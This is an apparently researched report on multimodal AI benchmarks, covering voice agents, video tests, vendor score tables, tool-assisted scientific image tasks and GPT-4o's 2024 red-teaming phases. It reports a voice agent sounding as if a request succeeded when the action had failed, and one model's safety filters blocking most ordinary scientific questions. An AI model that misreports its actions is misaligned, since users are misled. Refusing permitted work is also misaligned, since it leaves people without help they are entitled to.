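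The larger disagreement is between which agents people prefer and which complete their tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) noted that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was already the favorite in August, although it failed a quarter of its tasks. In some calls, the agent sounded as if it had completed the request when the necessary action had failed. The participants were paid testers who didn't depend on the result. Real customers might have changed their minds about such an agent later, when, for example, a pizza they had ordered didn't arrive.

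Participants generally preferred models that replied quickly, but speed doesn't explain the whole ranking. A version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live that takes almost three seconds to start speaking ranks above Phonic 1, which takes 0.61 seconds. Artificial Analysis measures this delay on Big Bench Audio's reasoning questions, so it may be shorter for requests such as ordering a pizza.

The uncertainty in τ-Voice scores also affects the index. xAI's first reasoning voice model completed 67% of the tasks in Sierra's results but 52% when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it. Artificial Analysis has since introduced a new version of the benchmark with a different simulated caller, and warns against comparing the new scores with the old ones.

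Vendors can also cite results from real calls. Riley (2026) reports in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google on speech-to-speech index* that SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, says its Grok Voice resolves about 70% of customer calls to Starlink without human help. That figure doesn't show how many customers got the right result, because it has no equivalent of the database check.

### DuplexWorld and the agent that does nothing

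In August 2026, *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues) tested five voice agents on a wider range of tasks. The benchmark has 156 scenarios, of which 144 count toward the results. Most are phone calls about banking, insurance, travel, healthcare or deliveries. The best agent, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, succeeded in 49% of its attempts.

Success rates depended heavily on subject matter. GPT-Realtime-2.1 succeeded in 20% of banking calls and 67% of travel calls, with the same software and kinds of conversation. A single percentage from τ-Voice's three industries therefore can't predict how an agent will do in a fourth. The agents' ranking changed much less between subjects, so it carries over better than their scores do.

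Conversational scores can be misleading. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic was the best of the five at ignoring coughs and side remarks and did reasonably well at turn-taking, but it completed only 1% of its tasks. An agent that rarely reacts will also ignore distractions. Checking the database has a similar weakness. If the correct outcome is to refuse a request and leave the records alone, an agent that does nothing passes. Bhosale and colleagues therefore also check what the agent said or refused to do in some scenarios.

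Together, the five agents still misheard about one in six spoken credentials, such as account numbers. If a caller had to give two, and errors were independent, the agent would mishear at least one in 1 − (5/6)² ≈ 31% of calls. The agent can ask again, but the τ-Voice reviewers found that even having the caller spell the credential didn't always help.

In the sixth setting, Pathfinding, the agent guides a pedestrian through a simulated city by phone. It has a map and the pedestrian's approximate position but doesn't know which way they are facing. Because the pedestrian keeps moving, an instruction like "Turn left" can become wrong a few seconds after the agent decides to say it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live got the pedestrian to the destination in 98% of realistic calls, but its official success rate was 49% because the route also had to be reasonably direct. With a looser limit on detours, the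 success rate would have been 80%.

Simulated callers make these tests repeatable but represent real users poorly. Those in τ-Voice and DuplexWorld speak only English and are more patient than real customers. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead used blind comparisons during real users' conversations in more than 60 languages. GPT-Realtime-1.5 often replied in the wrong language after short or noisy requests, a failure that an English-only test would be unlikely to reveal.

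## What does a video benchmark score measure?

A video benchmark score reflects a model's combined ability to recognize things in still frames, understand speech, use general knowledge and link events over time. On the best-known tests of 2024, the ability to link events had little effect on scores. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o could score up to 50% on Video-MME without any video, and that shuffling the frames hardly changed models' scores. Some newer tests block these shortcuts, and models still score far below people on the hardest ones.

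### An hour of film as a list of frames

A film reaches a model as still frames taken at intervals, sometimes with the soundtrack or subtitles. At Google's default of one frame per second, with 263 tokens per second for the picture and 32 for the sound, a one-hour film comes to

3,600 × (263 + 32) = 1,062,000 tokens

which is slightly too much for a context window of one million. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, describes a coarser setting that uses 66 tokens per frame instead of 258 and fits about three hours.

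Many open models receive a fixed number of frames, whatever the length of the film. If the frames are evenly spaced and an event is shorter than the gap between them, the chance that any frame shows the event is

chance = length of the event / time between frames

If a model is given 64 evenly spaced frames from a one-hour film, the frames are 56 seconds apart, so a two-second event has only a 3.6% chance of appearing in one. With 256 frames, the chance is 14%. At one frame per second, the model gets two frames of the event, but even these may not show what happened. For example, if a thief swaps two identical briefcases, a frame from the middle of the swap shows only a man with his hands on two briefcases.

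Software can also choose frames to suit the question. *Q-Frame* (2025) describes a method that scores how well each frame matches the question's wording. The method found the right moment for "Which player finished the dunk in the video?", which sampling at even intervals had missed. Neither method could answer a question about how often people take water breaks per workout, because the answer depends on several moments and on what happens between them.

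### Finding one frame in a long video

Google's 2024 tests of Gemini 1.5 included the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must find a small planted item in a very long input. Pichai and Hassabis reported that the model found a planted sentence 99% of the time in up to one million tokens of text. In a video version, the planted item is a single frame, for example one with a secret word written on it, and the model is asked for the word. *The One and a Half Gemini* quotes a post by Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind saying that Google tested the model on up to 2.8 million tokens of video. At 258 tokens per frame, that is about three hours. A year later, Gemini 2.5 Pro could consistently recall a one-second event from a 46-minute video.

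Finding a planted frame is much easier than following a plot. The question specifies what to look for, and one frame contains the whole answer. If the testers write the word on a frame already in the sample, it is certain to reach the model, whereas a real event could fall between two sampled frames. *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a harder question, about the cause of a man's injury. The model has to connect the injury, at 3:35 in the video, with the man's return at 27:30, and nothing in the question indicates either moment.

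Google also reports scores on ordinary questions about long videos. LVBench, for example, has 1,549 questions about 103 very long videos, according to *OmniVideo-R1* (2026). The figures for Gemini 3.7 Flash come from PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* (2026).

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.7 Flash, one frame per second | Gemini 3.7 Flash, choosing what to watch |
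|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1H-VideoQA | 72.2% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| LVBench | 65.7% | 78.7% | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Minerva (complex reasoning) | 52.8% | 67.6% | 73.7% | 79.0% |

Part of the progress may come from extra frames. In 2025 Google used at most 256 frames per video on every test except 1H-VideoQA, according to its *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5*.

The last column also suggests how much of each video a model needs to answer the questions. When Gemini 3.7 Flash chose what to watch, it used 47,700 tokens per question on 1H-VideoQA instead of 397,600, and its accuracy rose by one point. Most of the questions therefore seem to depend on a small part of each video, or on a transcript, which takes far fewer tokens than the picture. Token use fell by only 58% on Minerva, compared with 88% on the other two tests, so Minerva's questions probably depend on more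 of the video.

Other vendors' models scored lower on 1H-VideoQA. PPC Land estimates from Google's chart that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 80% and Claude Opus 5 about 65%, but Google chose the settings for both models.

### Video-MME and the effect of length

Video-MME, released in May 2024, became a standard video benchmark. It has 900 YouTube videos, of which 300 are short (11 seconds to 2 minutes), 300 medium (4 to 15 minutes) and 300 long (30 to 60 minutes). Every video comes with three questions with four options each. The questions cover 12 types of task, such as recognizing objects and actions, counting, reasoning about time and summarizing.

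| Model | Frames per video | Short | Medium | Long | All | All, with subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | One per second; one every two seconds for long videos | 81.7% | 74.3% | 67.4% | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 384 | 80.0% | 70.3% | 65.3% | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 with vision | 10 | 70.5% | 55.8% | 53.5% | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| VILA-1.5 (open) | 8 | 68.1% | 58.1% | 50.8% | 59.0% | 59.4% |

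Every model did worse on longer videos, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 14 points lower on long videos than on short ones. The drop can't be attributed to length alone, because questions about short videos are mostly about recognizing things, while those about long videos more often require reasoning. For models with a fixed number of frames, the gaps between frames also grow as videos get longer.

GPT-4 with vision received ten frames from each long video, or about one every four minutes for the average length of 41 minutes. It still answered 53.5% of the questions correctly, or 38% after correction for guessing. Fu and colleagues found that a person needs a median of about 15 minutes of footage to confirm an answer about a long video. Ten still images can't replace that much footage, so the model must have picked many answers on much weaker evidence than a person would need to confirm them.

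Subtitles helped Gemini 1.5 Pro most on long videos, where they added 10.1 points, compared with 2.8 on short ones. The soundtrack, which contains more than words but requires the model to recognize speech, added 6.2 points on long videos. In long sports videos, subtitles raised the score by 19 points, perhaps because commentators describe what happens on the field. The gains of different models aren't comparable, because Gemini received all the subtitles and the other models received only the lines that matched their frames, which meant ten lines for GPT-4 with vision.

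In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.3% on Video-MME with picture and sound, and 86.9% when it also received subtitles. The Video-MME team now describes the benchmark as close to saturation.

### No video, one frame or shuffled frames

Fu and colleagues tried to exclude questions that a model could answer without the video. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the questions alone, sent back those it could answer for revision, and reported that its accuracy without the video was below 15%. Feng and colleagues reported that GPT-4o scored up to 50% without the video, or 33% after correction for guessing. Both results can be true, because removing the questions that one model answers correctly will push that model's score below the 25% chance level, but another model may still be able to answer some of the remaining questions.

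One of the remaining questions asks about the event in which "the oldest individual Olympic swimming gold medallist in the video" won gold. A model that has learned swimming history can answer this without the video. Another asks what speed a car's dashboard displays, which can be answered from a single frame. A third, the only one of the three that depends on time, asks for the order in which a craft video introduces five topics.

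Two simple measures show how much a benchmark depends on several frames and on their order. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) defines them as

multiframe gain = accuracy on the full video − accuracy with one frame

order gain = accuracy on the full video − accuracy with shuffled frames

The order gain is small on older benchmarks. Feng and colleagues found that shuffling the frames barely changed the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini improved on one benchmark. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two versions of the open model LLaVA-OneVision kept more than 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks. Like the mirage score for images, that figure includes lucky guesses, so the models kept a smaller share of their above-chance accuracy.

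The shuffled-frame check can understate or overstate how much a benchmark depends on frame order. Many models receive a timestamp with each frame and could use it to restore the original order if the timestamps stay attached to their frames. A scrambled video is also unlike anything in a model's training data, so it may confuse the model even when the order doesn't matter.

Researchers have since built tests that do require frame order. DyBench, described in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scores questions in pairs, so a model that ignores the video and gives the same answer twice will usually fail. The paper's own model got 58.1% of the pairs right with the full video, 7.4% with one frame, 13.2% with shuffled frames and 1.1% with no video. Its multiframe gain is 50.7 points and its order gain is 44.9. Chance is 13.3%,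 so the model did no better than chance when the frames were shuffled. *TimeBlind* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5, which scored between 47% and 52% on single questions, around chance, when given one frame, shuffled frames or no video.

### Video-MME-v2 and its group scores

*Video-MME-v2* (April 2026) has 800 videos and 3,200 questions with eight options each, so guessing gets only 12.5% right. More than 80% of the videos date from 2025 or later, which reduces the chance that models saw them in training. The questions have three levels: gathering information, understanding change over time, and complex reasoning about subjects such as plots or social behavior. Nearly all the videos are shorter than 20 minutes, so the benchmark doesn't replace Video-MME's long-video section.

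Each video has a group of four related questions. In some groups, the questions test one skill in different ways, such as counting the players in a frame and then counting how often an action occurs in the whole video. If a model answers N of the four correctly, it earns

group score = (N / 4)²

so three correct answers earn 0.56 instead of 0.75. In other groups, the questions follow a chain of reasoning, for example from the signs that a character has died to the clues that he faked it and his reasons for doing so. There, answers after the first mistake earn nothing.

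Human experts scored 90.7 overall and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, scored 49.4. The paper treats the gap between Gemini's group score and its ordinary accuracy of 66.1% as evidence that models answer related questions inconsistently. But squaring lowers the score of any model that makes mistakes. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its answers are independent of each other, its expected score on the first kind of group is

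p² + p(1 − p) / 4

| | Average accuracy | Expected score if answers are independent | Reported score on these groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.9% | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 60.5% | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 37.1 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0% | 10.3 | 9.9 |

The formula predicts the reported scores to within two points, although the average accuracies also include the other kind of group. The group score therefore adds very little information beyond ordinary accuracy for these models. Accuracy is the fairer comparison, and there Gemini 3 Pro's 66% is still far below the 95% for people.

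GPT-5's result is probably too low because the model received only 50 frames per video, while Gemini 3 Pro received one frame per second. The largest Qwen3.5 model scored 30.6 overall with 64 frames and 39.1 with 512, though two smaller Qwen3.5 models did slightly worse with more frames.

### Old Hollywood films

*Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents questions about 61 complete films that were popular at the box office and are probably out of copyright. The questions cover plot, characters, symbols and point of view. One asks for the order in which four characters are arrested. Another asks who first sees a doctor enter a room, and one of the options is "We do as viewers".

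Questions about well-known films are prone to contamination because people discuss the films online. Three leading models answered about 40% of the original 779 questions correctly from the title and year alone. Removing 151 questions brought this down to about 25%, the chance level.

| What Gemini 3 Flash received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 26.6% |
| 256 frames, no sound | 39.3% |
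| Written captions of frames, no sound | 46.0% |
| A transcript of the dialogue | 48.1% |
| Written captions of clips with sound | 58.9% |
| The full video with sound | 61.1% |

People scored 82.0% on a sample of 133 questions. Some of their errors came from ambiguous questions, so 100% isn't a realistic target. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the other models from large vendors, were also small, so the leading models may do better.

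Searching for relevant frames did not work here. An agent using Gemini 3 Flash, which started with eight frames and looked for others that matched the question, scored 28.8%, about ten points below the same model given 256 evenly spaced frames. The agent could choose from only 64 frames per film and had no dialogue, which may explain part of the gap. But the result also fits the idea that following a story takes more than finding a matching frame, since a search for frames that resemble the question won't find clues that the question doesn't mention.

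### Sound and picture together

Scores were 21.8 points higher with the full video than with the 256 frames, but the full video added thousands of frames as well as the soundtrack. The captions help separate the two effects. Scores were 6.7 points higher with captions based on one frame every two seconds than with the 256 frames, and another 12.9 points higher with captions of clips with sound. Sound therefore probably accounts for most of the gain, though this division is rough because reading a caption is different from receiving the frames.

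A higher score with both dialogue and frames than with either alone doesn't prove that a model combines them. After correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Flash scored 31% from the dialogue alone and 19% from the 256 frames alone. With the full video it scored 48%, close to the 50% sum of those two scores. A model could get the same result by answering some questions from the dialogue and others from the frames, without connecting the two.

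Some of the questions require both the picture and the words. One asks what washing dishes symbolizes in a musical number, based on the lyrics, so the model has to find the scene visually and use the lyrics to interpret it. *Video-MME-v2* has whole categories of such questions, including whether the tone of the sound fits the mood of the scene. These categories belong to its first level, where adding sound raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 43.2 to 64.0. On the second level, which covers change over time, sound added only 4.6 points.

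*DyBench* and *TimeBlind* give the clearest evidence that a model has to link events in order, while *Video-MME-v2* and the Hollywood films test sound and picture together better. To measure whether models combine the two, researchers could count the questions that a model answers correctly with the full video but misses both with the sound alone and with the picture alone. If each question has four options, they would also have to repeat it several times, because a lucky guess on the full video would otherwise be counted as combining sound and picture.

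## Why do reported scores differ for the same model?

The same model can score differently depending on the prompt, the rule for recognizing an answer, the number of attempts and the available tools. Meta reported a score of 83.4% for Llama 3.2 11B on the chart benchmark ChartQA, but the model scored 14.8% when Mistral's researchers ran the same test. In *Pixtral 12B* (Agrawal, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), they traced most of the gap to the format of the model's answers.

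### What the launch tables compared

In 2024, vendors usually launched a model with a table comparing its scores with those of rival models. The vendor often ran only its own model and copied the other scores from its rivals' reports, as Anthropic did for Claude 3. The table below shows vendors' own figures for six models. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro come from Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, which took them from OpenAI and Google.

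| Model | MMMU | MathVista | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 63.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 64.5% | 70.5% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.2% | 63.9% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 60.3% | 57.3% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.4% | 50.5% | 80.8% |
| Pixtral 12B | 52.0% | 58.3% | 81.8% |

Vendors also chose which other tests to report. Meta and Mistral published scores on VQAv2, an older test with everyday photographs, while Anthropic and Alibaba left it out. Mistral's table omitted AI2D, a test on scientific diagrams that both Anthropic and Alibaba reported. Alibaba's table in *Qwen2-VL* (2024) has 22 rows for image tests, with four blanks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two for GPT-4o. Both models lack scores for InfoVQA and TextVQA, on which Qwen2-VL 72B beat the previous best scores, so a reader can't tell whether it also beat GPT-4o.

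Test settings could differ even within one row of a results table. In Klu's copy of the Claude 3 launch table, Claude 3 Opus scores 80.8% on ChartQA and GPT-4 with vision scores 78.5%. Both models reasoned step by step, but GPT-4's prompt included four solved examples and Claude's included none. Google specified that its first Gemini models used "pixel only" input, without a separate program to extract text from the images. A model that also received the extracted text would have had an easier task on scanned pages.

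Scores also depend on how many times the model answers each question. On the written test GSM8K, Anthropic compared a Claude 3 Opus score based on one answer per question with a Gemini score based on 32 answers per question. On MATH, another written test, Claude 3 Opus scored 61% with one answer and 73.7% when Anthropic took its most common answer out of 32.

One advantage of copying vendors' published scores is that each vendor knows how to get the best out of its own model. But the choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Alibaba's table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet two scores on AI2D, 80.2% and, in parentheses, the 94.7% that Anthropic published. Qwen2-VL 72B scored 88.1%, about eight points above the first and almost seven below the second.

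### How Llama 3.2 lost 69 points on ChartQA

Mistral's researchers used the same ChartQA prompt for every model, instructing it to describe the image, reason step by step and end with "Final Answer:" followed by the answer. Llama 3.2 tended to write "Answer:" in bold instead, and the scoring program marked such replies wrong even when the answer was right. The researchers then rescored the same replies under looser rules.

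| What the program accepted | Llama 3.2 11B | Pixtral 12B |
|---|---|---|
| "Final Answer:" and the answer | 14.8% | 81.8% |
| Also "Answer:" and the answer | 20.4% | 81.9% |
| Also bold type and similar formatting | 29.9% | 81.9% |
| The correct answer anywhere in the reply | 78.5% | 82.0% |

The last rule accounts for most of the recovery, but it is too lenient. It accepts "6000" when the correct answer is 6. It could also credit a model that mentions the right number while reasoning but gives a wrong final answer. The accuracy of Llama's replies is therefore between 29.9% and 78.5%.

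It is probably closer to the upper figure. Pixtral also reasoned step by step, and the generous rule raised its score by only 0.1 points, so the rule seems to have credited few of its wrong answers. However, with a prompt adapted to Llama and the same generous rule, the larger Llama 3.2 90B scored 91.7%, six points more than Meta had reported, which is some evidence against this.

DocVQA, the test on scanned pages, gives partial credit but can still punish a correct answer for its wording. If the answer is 10482 and a model replies "The answer is 10482", 14 of the reply's 19 characters are superfluous. The score is

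1 − 14/19 = 0.26

and since DocVQA gives no credit below one half, the model gets zero. Llama 3.2 90B often replied in this way, and removing the introductory words raised its score by about five points.

Answer format doesn't explain every gap. Claude 3 Haiku scored 74.6% on DocVQA in Mistral's test and 88.8% in Anthropic's report, and looser scoring did not narrow the gap. Lower image resolution is one possible cause.

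### A prompt that suits one model and hurts another

Mistral also compared its detailed prompts with vague ones common in open-source test software, such as "Select the correct answer from the options above". This wording doesn't specify whether to reply with a letter or a phrase.

| Model | ChartQA, vague | ChartQA, detailed | MMMU, vague | MMMU, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 85.1% | 55.0% | 68.6% |
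| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.6% | 87.6% | 48.6% | 68.0% |
| Pixtral 12B | 84.3% | 81.8% | 45.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 83.4% | 41.2% | 46.7% | 48.1% |

Two small open models beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ChartQA by at least 25 points when the prompt was vague. With the detailed prompt, Claude came first and Qwen2-VL's score fell by half. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that small models may do worse with detailed prompts because such prompts differ from those in the benchmarks' training sets. They attribute the large models' gains to the clearer format, but the detailed prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which may have contributed.

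Wording mattered much less once the format was clear and the scoring was loose. When the researchers tried ten versions of the detailed prompt on four open models, the standard deviation of each model's scores was at most 2.1 points.

Mistral was comparing its own model with its rivals, and the choice of method decided who won.

| Model and source of the score | MMMU | MathVista | ChartQA | DocVQA |
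|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B, Mistral's common test | 52.0% | 58.3% | 81.8% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, Mistral's common test | 48.1% | 53.7% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, Alibaba's report | 54.1% | 58.2% | 83.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, test adapted to the model | 50.6% | 63.7% | 83.4% | 94.5% |

Pixtral led on three of the four benchmarks in Mistral's common test, but in Alibaba's figures Qwen2-VL led on three and was almost level on MathVista. Mistral designed its common prompts to reproduce the published scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is a reasonable goal, but the prompts favor models that follow long formatting instructions. This ability matters more to a company whose software needs answers in a fixed format than to someone who only wants to ask questions about charts.

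Adapting the test to each model can give some models an unfair advantage. For Qwen2-VL, the researchers changed the prompt according to the type of answer, for example by asking for a number with two decimal places. Such prompts reveal something about the answer, which may be why the model's MathVista score was 5.5 points higher than the one Alibaba reported.

### Shared test software

VLMEvalKit and LMMs-Eval are open-source harnesses, programs that send test questions to a model and score its replies. They can run many models through the same code, so comparisons no longer have to rely on copied scores. But sharing code doesn't determine which prompt is fair to every model, as Mistral's common test shows.

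Stanford's *VHELM* (2024) makes the prompting method an explicit part of each result. Each evaluation specifies the aspect it measures, a task with its dataset, the way the model is prompted, and the scoring rule. The eight aspects include bias, toxicity and robustness as well as reasoning and visual perception, so a model that does well on exams can still do badly on other aspects. AHELM extends the approach to models that accept audio. But *VHELM* uses 21 existing datasets, and standardizing the procedure doesn't fix any questions that a model can answer without the image.

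Another approach is to publish every individual answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI2D_TEST* contains about 771,000 answers from 254 models, and the lab's *MathVista MINI* contains about 253,000 from 263 models. The lab marks AI2D as saturated and MathVista as not yet saturated. Researchers can use these answers to check which questions separate two models, instead of comparing only their totals. But the data record whether an answer matched the key, so a correct answer in an unexpected format may count as wrong.

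Independent testers can also score only part of a benchmark. On MMMU-Pro, the harder exam benchmark by Yue and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon lead Artificial Analysis' ranking with 89% each. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists only the ten-option questions, not the screenshot version that makes up half of the creators' score. Leaving out the screenshots would have raised GPT-4o's score by about two points.

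### Votes on image chats

Chatbot Arena uses people's preferences instead of an answer key. In its vision section, users send an image and a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. They can accept "Answer: 6" as easily as "Final Answer: 6". They also choose their own images, so no developer can train on a fixed list of questions.

The gap between Pixtral and Llama 3.2 11B looks much smaller in ratings from October 2024 than in Mistral's strict ChartQA scores. Pixtral had 1076 points and Llama 1032. By the usual Elo formula, that 44-point lead means Pixtral would win about 56% of the votes in a direct comparison. GPT-4o, with 1208 points, would beat Pixtral about 68% of the time.

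Votes are a weaker guide to accuracy. In Mistral's test, the open model LLaVA-OneVision 72B scored higher than Claude 3 Haiku on four of five benchmarks, with a 17-point lead on DocVQA, but its arena rating was eight points lower. Users may have preferred Haiku's writing or asked about things the benchmarks don't test, and the rating alone can't show which. Users who don't know the answer to a question may also vote for a response that is fluent but wrong.

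Mistral built a small benchmark, MM-MT-Bench, to predict such votes. It has 92 conversations about charts, tables, documents and other images, and GPT-4o grades each reply from 1 to 10. Agrawal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between its scores and the arena ratings. Much of this correlation comes from the two strongest models, which lead on both measures. Among the other eight models for which the paper gives both scores, the correlation is about 0.8.

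### The same 161 tasks with and without tools

By 2026, many testers let models write code to inspect images, which can change a score more than switching to a new model does. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 questions about scientific images such as gels, cell photographs and maps of DNA. The questions require short written answers, so guessing adds little to the score. In the standard test, models see the question and the image and answer without tools. *VIALS* also tests models with tools to crop, enlarge and measure the same images.

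| Model | Harness with tools | Without tools | With tools | Tokens with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 26.5% | 49.1% | 40 times as many |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 26.5% | 40.4% | 11 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | OpenCode | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139 times |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28 times |
| GLM-4.6V | OpenCode | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10 times |

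On identical questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5% without tools, 40.4% in the open-source OpenCode and 49.1% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. It tied for first place without tools but fell well behind Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 with them. It used about three and a half times as many tokens in Codex as in OpenCode, so the extra work may explain the higher score just as well as any feature of the software.

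Lau and colleagues consider the standard test the better measure of vision because scientists can read these images without software. They take the gains from tools as evidence that the models often had the necessary knowledge but could not apply it to what they perceived. A laboratory that wants correct answers may not care how the model gets them, unless the cost is too high.

The study has no score for Claude Fable 5, one of the leading models, because the model's safety filters blocked most of the questions.

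### Three runs and three possible scores

Artificial Analysis' version, VIALS-AA, uses the same 161 tasks but always provides tools. A model has no internet access and can take up to 100 turns, where a turn is one response with or without a tool call. It attempts every task three times, and the headline score is the share of tasks it gets right in all three runs. Lau and colleagues instead report the average accuracy of three runs.

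At launch on November 6, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 103 tasks (64%), ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 101. In Artificial Analysis's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, both models solved around three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra solved 63% in all three runs and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 45%.

A model's average accuracy must lie between the share of tasks it answered correctly all three times and the share it answered correctly at least once. GPT-6 Astra gave one or two correct answers out of three on about 12% of tasks, so its average was between roughly 67% and 71%. Kimi K3.1 Pro had such mixed results on about 30% of tasks, so its average was between 55% and 65%. A vendor could use the same recorded answers to truthfully describe the two models as level, a few points apart or 18 points apart, depending on which measure it reported.

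Which score matters depends on how the model is used. A scientist who will check every answer against other evidence can benefit from a model that is right once in three attempts, but an automated system that reads thousands of images unchecked needs one that is right every time. Even for Kimi K3.1 Pro, success was far from random. If each run had the same independent chance of success on every task, a model that solved 75% of tasks at least once in three runs would solve only 5% all three times.

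Small differences between scores mean little here, whichever rule the tester uses. With 161 tasks, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so Gemini 4 Carbon's two-task lead could easily be due to chance.

### Finding protein spot 22

One VIALS task uses an image from gel electrophoresis, which separates proteins by making them move through a gel. A protein's height in the image shows its molecular weight. The model has to find spot number 22 and use the vertical axis to read its weight range in kilodaltons (kDa), the usual unit for proteins. The correct answer is 40–50 kDa.

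GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it four times and gave the right answer after six turns, without measuring anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns, measuring the reference bands beside the axis and calculating the molecular weight at several heights. It placed the center of the faint spot at 48.7 kDa and the printed label "22" slightly higher, at 53 kDa.

Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and opened images 20 times, adding grids and reference lines, but answered 50–70 kDa. It seems to have used the position of the label and its arrow instead of the spot. Its tools made the measurement more precise but could not identify which feature to measure.

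Limits on tool use can also affect a model's score. Scale Labs allows at most 20 tool calls per task in another benchmark with images and tools, although its human experts usually need fewer than five. Artificial Analysis allows 100 turns in VIALS-AA and 250 in the office-work benchmark MKA. A strict limit hurts models that check their work many times, whether or not the checking helps. Across all of VIALS-AA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls.

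### What a correct answer costs

The cost per task in VIALS-AA ranged from $0.02 for GPT-6 Luna to $1.77 for Grok 4.7, a nearly 99-fold difference when calculated from the unrounded costs. Attempting all 161 tasks once would cost about $3 with the cheapest model and $285 with the most expensive.

More expensive models did not reliably score higher. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59% at $0.06 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, the equivalent of about three more tasks, at roughly 30 times the cost. A ranking that leaves out cost would put Claude first, but a laboratory with 100,000 images would pay around $180,000 to use it, compared with around $6,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

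Cost also affects whether a comparison is fair. A cheap model could attempt each question many times and submit its most common answer for less than the cost of an expensive model's single attempt. VIALS-AA doesn't test this strategy, which would help only if the model's errors varied from run to run.

### Taking an image test without vision

A model without native vision can also attempt VIALS-AA. Artificial Analysis gives the image viewer only to models that accept images, but every model receives the image files, Python and a program that extracts printed text. On the gel task, a text-only model could use code to find the label "22", look for dark pixels near it and calculate the weight from their height in the image. The model itself would process only the numbers and text that its code returned.

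A good VIALS-AA score is therefore evidence that a model can extract information from scientific images, but not necessarily that it can see. A model with an image viewer may not rely on the images it views. Shao, Yang and colleagues let models request a crop or enlargement but replaced the returned picture with a note that the software had skipped it. They argue that much of the benefit of such tools comes from writing the request, in which the model states where to look and what to find. This may explain less of the gain on VIALS, where models can also use code to measure distances they could not judge by eye.

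To separate sight from code, testers could run VIALS-AA on the same model with and without the image viewer.

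## Did safety testing cover the new inputs and outputs?

Safety testing in 2024 only partly covered the new inputs and outputs. OpenAI checked whether GPT-4o would imitate a user's voice, identify a stranger from a recording or answer harmful requests made aloud. But it used text to test the model's ability to help with hacking, biological threats and autonomous action. Of the four categories of catastrophic risk OpenAI tracked, persuasion was the only one it also tested in speech.

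### More than 100 testers and one "squeezed" week

GPT-4o is the most useful case from that year because OpenAI's system card gives the modality of most tests. More than 100 people from outside the company red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to provoke harmful or unexpected behavior, in four phases between early March and late June 2024. They spoke 45 languages between them.

| Phase | Testers | Inputs | Outputs | Conversations |
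|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Text, audio | Text, audio | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Text, audio, images | Text, audio | Single exchanges and longer ones |
| 3 | 65 | Text, audio, images | Text, audio, images | Longer ones |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio | Live, in the iPhone app |

Testers could generate images only in the third phase and use video only in the fourth. The card's results tables cover text and speech but not video or generated images.

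OpenAI released GPT-4o for text and images on May 13, in the middle of this work, and the testers continued for about six more weeks. OpenAI had earlier said there were more than 70 testers. It published the card on August 8, about a week after the first subscribers received the voice mode, while red teaming of the API was still under way.

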